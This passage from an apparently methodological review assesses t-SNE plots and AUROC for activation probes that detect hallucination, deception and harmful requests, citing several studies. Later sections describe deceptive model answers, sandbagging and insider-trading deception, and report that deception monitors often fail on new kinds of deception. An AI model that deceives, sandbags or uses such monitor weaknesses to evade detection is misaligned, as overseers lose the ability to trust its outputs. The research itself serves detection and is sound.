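A scatterplot can show individual answers, with the probe's score on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the direction perpendicular to the probe along which the activations vary most. Colouring the points by topic or source shows whether the score follows a confounder. The points must be held-out answers, because an overfitted probe can perfectly separate training answers even when their labels are random.

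A t-SNE plot still has uses that these plots lack. It can show islands within a class, mislabelled answers and groups that nobody expected. A paper that prints one should state:

- the layer and token position, and how the researcher chose them;
- how many answers of each class the plot contains, where they come from, whether they are held-out, and whether any were left out;
- any scaling or PCA before t-SNE;
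- the software version, perplexity, starting positions, and any exaggeration kept to the end;
- the seeds tried, the number of maps drawn, and the rule for picking the printed one;
- neighbourhood purity in activation space and on the map, with the value for shuffled labels;
- the detector's AUROC at the same layer on held-out data, with an interval, and its true positive rate at a stated false positive rate.

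Most of this fits into a caption, such as this one with invented numbers: "The plot shows layer 20 activations at the last token of 200 honest and 200 deceptive held-out answers, with none removed. We ran t-SNE without PCA, using perplexity 30 and a random start with the seed fixed in advance. Purity was 0.91 in activation space and 0.93 on the map, compared with 0.50 for shuffled labels. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) and caught 80% of deceptive answers at a 5% false positive rate."

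## Published detectors that show a t-SNE plot beside AUROC

Three recent papers on hallucination (fluent answers that are false or unsupported) report a t-SNE plot with an AUROC and draw a conclusion from the plot. Readers can check each conclusion against other numbers in the same paper. Two studies of deception and one of harmful requests test how a detector performs on a different data set, which neither a plot nor an ordinary AUROC measures.

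### Distinct clusters beside an AUROC of 0.925

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a consumer graphics card. The paper's strongest claim about a plot concerns Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. The data are 400 answers supplied by the benchmark, one correct and one incorrect for each question. The model only read these answers, so the probes detect false text rather than the model's own hallucinations.

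Aiersilan recorded the activation at each answer's last token, trained probes on 70% of the answers and tested them on 20%. At layer 19 of 28, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.925 and a linear probe 0.915. According to its caption, a t-SNE plot of the same layer (perplexity 30) shows two distinct clusters with a thin margin between them. Aiersilan concludes that the plot confirms a "genuine geometric separation in hidden-state space, not an artifact of the linear classifier".

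The held-out AUROC had already shown that the probe does more than fit its training answers. The plot can add information about which answers are neighbours. Each answer is paired with another answer to the same question that has the opposite label. If the question had the largest influence on the activations, many answers would appear near their partners, and the colours would mix. Two clusters by label would mean that the difference between correct and incorrect answers is large compared with the differences between questions. That would be informative, but a difference in wording could produce the clusters as easily as a difference in truth.

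The clusters are probably less clean than the caption suggests. The better probe classified 83% of the test answers correctly, which leaves about 13 errors among 80. This is consistent with its AUROC of 0.925, which would allow about 85% accuracy at the best threshold if the scores were normally distributed. Either many dots lie in the wrong cluster, or the classes overlap only in a thin margin and a vote among nearest neighbours should make far fewer errors than the probe. Measuring neighbourhood purity would distinguish these two cases.

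The AUROC is also too uncertain to justify three decimals. With 40 test answers of each class, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about 0.86 to 0.99. Aiersilan apparently chose the block by its test AUROC too, but estimates that using one fixed block per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. The split doesn't keep the two answers to a question together, so many pairs have one answer in the training set and the other in the test set. This probably didn't inflate the result, because a probe that learned to associate a training question with a label would tend to mislabel that question's other answer.

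Repetition is a bigger worry in the paper's synthetic benchmark, where linear probes reached 0.998 to 1.000. The description lists 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, each with one true and one false statement. That makes 156 statements, but the benchmark contains 400. If statements repeat, a random split puts copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets, and the probe can score well by memorising them.

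Aiersilan also drew plots without using a probe to choose the block. For each model and data set, these show the block with the highest separation ratio, which is the distance between the class centres divided by the spread within classes. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, this is block 19, the same block the probe selected, which supports the plot. In 6 of the 12 combinations, the ratio is highest at block 0, the word embeddings that the model starts from, where the t-SNE plots show overlapping clouds and the probe is weaker. Aiersilan attributes these high ratios to individual words. The block 0 results contradict the paper's claim that the ratio and the probe's AUROC level off at the same depth in every combination.

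### Signals already present at the first layer

In Aiersilan's study, the highest AUROCs on natural text, 0.997 to 0.998, are on HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of relevant facts. A much simpler score, which needs no training, also does well on these data. It is the entropy of the first block's attention weights at the answer's last token. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and their entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread. This score has an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B.

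Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. But attention in the first block depends only on the word embeddings and their positions, so its entropy can reflect only which tokens the text contains, how many there are and where they appear. For example, a correct answer may repeat a word from the passage, and attention can spread over more tokens when the answer is longer. Anyone could measure word overlap and answer length from the text without a language model. These cues may account for much of the probes' near-perfect AUROC on HaluEval-QA, and clean clusters in a t-SNE plot would not be evidence against this.

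These results don't hold on TruthfulQA, where the best of three blocks reached an AUROC of only 0.489 for Qwen. That rules out one surface cue but not others, such as more cautious wording in correct answers. A text-only classifier would test for these, but Aiersilan doesn't report one.

Goel and colleagues used a stricter design for reasoning errors. Each arithmetic problem appears once with a correct earlier step and once with a wrong one, while the question and number of steps stay the same. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning which problems are hard. In all five model settings, the best probes still reached an AUROC above 0.98.

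Surface cues may account for much of this as well. At layer 0, before the first block, the last token's embedding gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, presumably because every prompt ends with the same token. After one block, the AUROC rises by between 0.38 and 0.41. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal comes from computation rather than token identity. Yet the average over all tokens already gives an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. They attribute this to tokens that come after the network has processed the error, but at layer 0 the network hasn't processed anything, so the 0.91 must come from which tokens the text contains, such as an unusually large number or an odd unit.

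The jump at the last token could have the same origin, because attention in the first block can combine the embeddings of earlier tokens there. Goel and colleagues concede in a footnote that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label. Their best evidence for something more abstract comes from off-by-one results, because these look like ordinary numbers. In tests that held out one error type at a time, the AUROC for off-by-one results ranged from 0.916 to 0.992 across models.

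When Goel and colleagues used the same probes to predict whether an error would lead to a wrong final answer, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, which is about chance. Neither the 0.98 AUROC nor a plot coloured by whether the earlier step was wrong shows how well the probes would predict wrong final answers.

Goel and colleagues print no t-SNE plot. They pair each clean problem with a corrupted copy to control for a confounder, which might make a t-SNE plot look bad without weakening the detector. If each clean problem and its corrupted copy were nearest neighbours, purity for one neighbour would be 0 and every small clump on the plot would contain both colours, but a linear probe could still rank almost all pairs correctly.

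### Two kinds of hallucination

Whether hallucinations form their own cluster may depend on how they arise. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They call a false answer an associated hallucination if it draws on something the model has learned about the person. In their example, the model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned alongside him. An unassociated hallucination is a plausible false answer produced without such a link.

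The false answers were sorted by how much the model's predictions changed when its attention to the person's name was blocked. A false answer counts as associated if the change exceeds the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The t-SNE plot shows LLaMA's last-token activations at layer 25. Unassociated hallucinations form a distinct cluster, while associated ones largely overlap with the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues also computed silhouette scores from the activations, and trained probes on the last layer with 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers. They tested each probe on 200 more of each and repeated this with five random splits:

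| Model | False answers compared with correct ones | Silhouette score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated | 0.397 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Associated | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Unassociated | 0.327 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Associated | −0.001 | 0.63 |

Associated hallucinations are harder to detect than the other kind by visual separation, silhouette score and AUROC, even though the plot and the probe use different layers. Their silhouette score of 0.002 suggests no separation, but their AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, and a better layer or more training data might raise it further. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that associated hallucinations are undetectable.

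A single AUROC for all hallucinations would hide the difference between the associated and unassociated kinds. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.93 for the unassociated kind and 0.69 for the associated kind, its AUROC on LLaMA's actual mixture, which is 84% unassociated, would be 0.89. A plot with one colour for all hallucinations would mislead in the same way. Most of the dots in that colour would form a cluster, and readers could easily dismiss the rest, the associated hallucinations, as noise. These make up a larger share of hallucinations for well-known people. In the group with the most Wikipedia page views, they were 29% of LLaMA's hallucinations, compared with 16% overall.

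The plot may mostly divide obscure people from famous ones. Page views alone separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 for LLaMA, not far below the probe's 0.93, but they are no better than chance (0.48) for associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge and not whether the answer is true.

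A detector trained on such data would probably flag correct answers about obscure people. Cheang and colleagues found something similar when they trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The trained model refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but it also refused 29.5% of those it had answered correctly and only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations.

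Some of the visual separation probably follows from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues selected unassociated hallucinations by how little information flows from the name to the last token, and activations that receive little information about individual people tend to resemble one another. They acknowledge that their attention results depend on this selection, and the plot and the AUROC probably do too. But they did not sort the correct answers this way, so the method alone doesn't guarantee that the two groups separate.

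### Partial clusters and a stronger probe

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, report a less tidy plot. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2, a data set that includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. They used a second language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to label each answer by whether the passage supported it. They then trained five probes on 10,500 answers and tested them on another 5,000.

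One paper stored the activations of all 32 layers at up to 96 tokens for each answer. t-SNE and PCA plots of pooled activations showed "partial clustering", while the best probe, a small transformer that reads every layer and token, reached an AUROC of 0.858. The plots seem to understate this detector because the two use different inputs. The simplest probe reads only the average over all layers and tokens, which is closer to what was plotted. Its AUROC was 0.744, and partial clustering is about what one would expect at that level. The best probe's extra 0.11 came from its greater flexibility and from information that averaging removes, so a plot of averages couldn't show it.

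Salehmohamed and colleagues conclude that the partial separation reflects hallucination in the activations and is not merely an artefact of differences in the output. The second claim doesn't follow. The model computes its output from these activations, so when the text differs, the activations will usually differ too. Answer length is one such difference. The researchers pad short answers with zeros to 96 tokens. Unless their code leaves these zeros out of the average, the vector for a 24-token answer has about a quarter of the magnitude of the vector for a 96-token answer, and t-SNE would then partly sort the answers by length.

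Refusals are another possible cause. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so, and refusals such as "not enough information" resemble one another. They could form a cluster of supported answers that has little to do with how the model represents facts. Colouring the map by length, and then by refusal, would check both explanations.

The paper's comparison with simpler methods doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't control for surface cues, which would require a classifier trained on the wording and length of the answers. Four measures of how similar an answer is to the reference answers had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. High similarity should indicate a supported answer, so a fair comparison reverses the scores. This gives AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.59, still far below 0.858.

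Salehmohamed and colleagues also scored about 10,000 answers from the pool they had used for training and model selection. The results show how misleading such a score can be:

| Probe | AUROC on the training pool | AUROC on test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on the overall average | 0.953 | 0.744 |
| Small network on each layer's average | 0.866 | 0.807 |
| Transformer on all layers and tokens together | 0.926 | 0.849 |
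| Transformer within layers, then across them | 0.895 | 0.858 |
| Attention across layers at each token | 0.919 | 0.829 |

The probe with the highest AUROC on the training pool had the lowest on the test answers. Salehmohamed and colleagues warn against treating the first column as performance, but they still cite it to support their claim that the activations contain information about hallucination. An overfitted probe could produce the same numbers without any such information, so the evidence for their claim is the second column.

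### Agreement between plots and AUROCs

Matching each plot with the probe closest to it gives four comparisons:

| Classes | Description of the plot | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B | Distinct cluster | 0.93 |
| Correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Distinct clusters, thin margin | 0.925 |
| Supported and unsupported SQuAD answers, LLaMA-2-7B | Partial clustering | 0.744 |
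| Correct answers and associated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B | Substantial overlap | 0.69 |

The four cases fall in about the same order by separation in the plots as by AUROC, much as Rauber and colleagues found for images. But four cases are few, and the researchers probably knew the AUROCs when they described the plots. Aiersilan, for example, describes the clusters for Llama-3.1-8B as consistent with its AUROC of 0.914.

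The agreement between each plot and the AUROC beside it is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because both depend on the same model, answers and labels. If the Mistral judge tended to mark long answers as unsupported, the plot's colours and the AUROC would both reflect length. Repeating the analysis with human labels for a few hundred answers would test the judge's labels, which the plot can't do.

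Another possible confounder is who wrote the answers. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.983 on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its dataset pairs the official correct answers with wrong answers written by Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, so a detector could score well by recognising that model's style. HaluEval's false answers also come from a language model, and both Alvi and colleagues and Aiersilan report AUROCs above 0.98 on it. Both HaluEval results may therefore share the same flaw, in which case neither confirms the other.

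Even on one benchmark, AUROC depends heavily on the set-up. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, Alvi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.894 for SAPLMA, an established type of probe, while Aiersilan reports 0.998 for probes modelled on it. Alvi and colleagues describe SAPLMA as using the last layer, whereas Aiersilan chose the best layer. Such a difference is weak evidence about whether one model represents truth more clearly than another.

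### Near-perfect detectors on new data

Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same data set and names transfer to other data as the next step. For deception, Kumar has taken this step with three kinds of data. In addition to the factual questions answered under honest and deceptive prompts, there are conversations in which the model deceives in a role, and examples from the MASK benchmark in which the answer contradicts the model's own estimated belief. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gives these AUROCs:

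| Probe trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was perfect on its own kind of data, but most were at or below chance on the others. Across all four model sizes, only 3 of the 24 transfers exceeded an AUROC of 0.8. Choosing the layer that suits the new data didn't help, and in the two largest models it lowered AUROC by an average of 0.048 and 0.028.

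Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.15 into 0.85, so the probe's direction is related to contradicted beliefs but has the wrong sign. The factual probe's AUROC on contradicted beliefs is about 0.22 in the two smaller models but 0.75 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Because the sign changes with model size, nobody could safely correct for it in advance.

A text-only control wouldn't have predicted these failures. Kumar's word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.56 on the factual questions, so the wording of the answers barely helps predict the labels. The classifier's input evidently excluded the system prompts, which would have made the labels obvious. The activations do depend on the prompt, so a probe can detect the prompt's influence even when the answer's wording doesn't reflect it.

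Separate t-SNE plots for the three kinds of deception could each show two clean clusters even if the detectors don't transfer from one kind to another. A joint plot of all three might show six clusters, but t-SNE doesn't preserve directions between distant clusters. The joint plot therefore can't show whether activations shift in the same direction from honest to deceptive answers in each data set, which a linear probe needs in order to transfer.

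Transfer can fail even when the new activations contain enough information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* applies one deception probe to two insider-trading scenarios and to sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. It also trains new probes on each target, using only the 100 principal components to which the study limits its search:

| Target | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the target |
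|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Even in the "report" scenario, the easiest target for a new probe, the original probe's AUROC is 0.24 lower than the new one's. A researcher who saw clear clusters in a t-SNE plot of this target could correctly conclude that the classes are separable, but would be wrong to predict that the existing detector would separate them well. The second column requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which someone monitoring for unknown kinds wouldn't have.

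Wang and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests that were more than 98% accurate on their own data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on other data sets. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs for deception, but they are the relevant figures for anyone who plans to use a probe with its original threshold.

Sometimes the new activations may contain less information to begin with. Alvi and colleagues report that AUROC for Mistral-7B on HaluEval falls from 0.984 in English to 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. They attribute the low Amharic score to the language model's poor recall of facts in that language. If they are right, a new probe direction would help less than it did for insider trading.

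More varied training data can fix some failures. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. On these answers, the largest model's original probe performed at about chance. After training on the plain answers and four of the styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four, and 0.979 in the model with 4 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the earlier probes failed because their training data were too narrow, not because the activations lacked the signal. The test covered only new styles of instructed deception, and a probe that detects the instruction to deceive could also have passed it.
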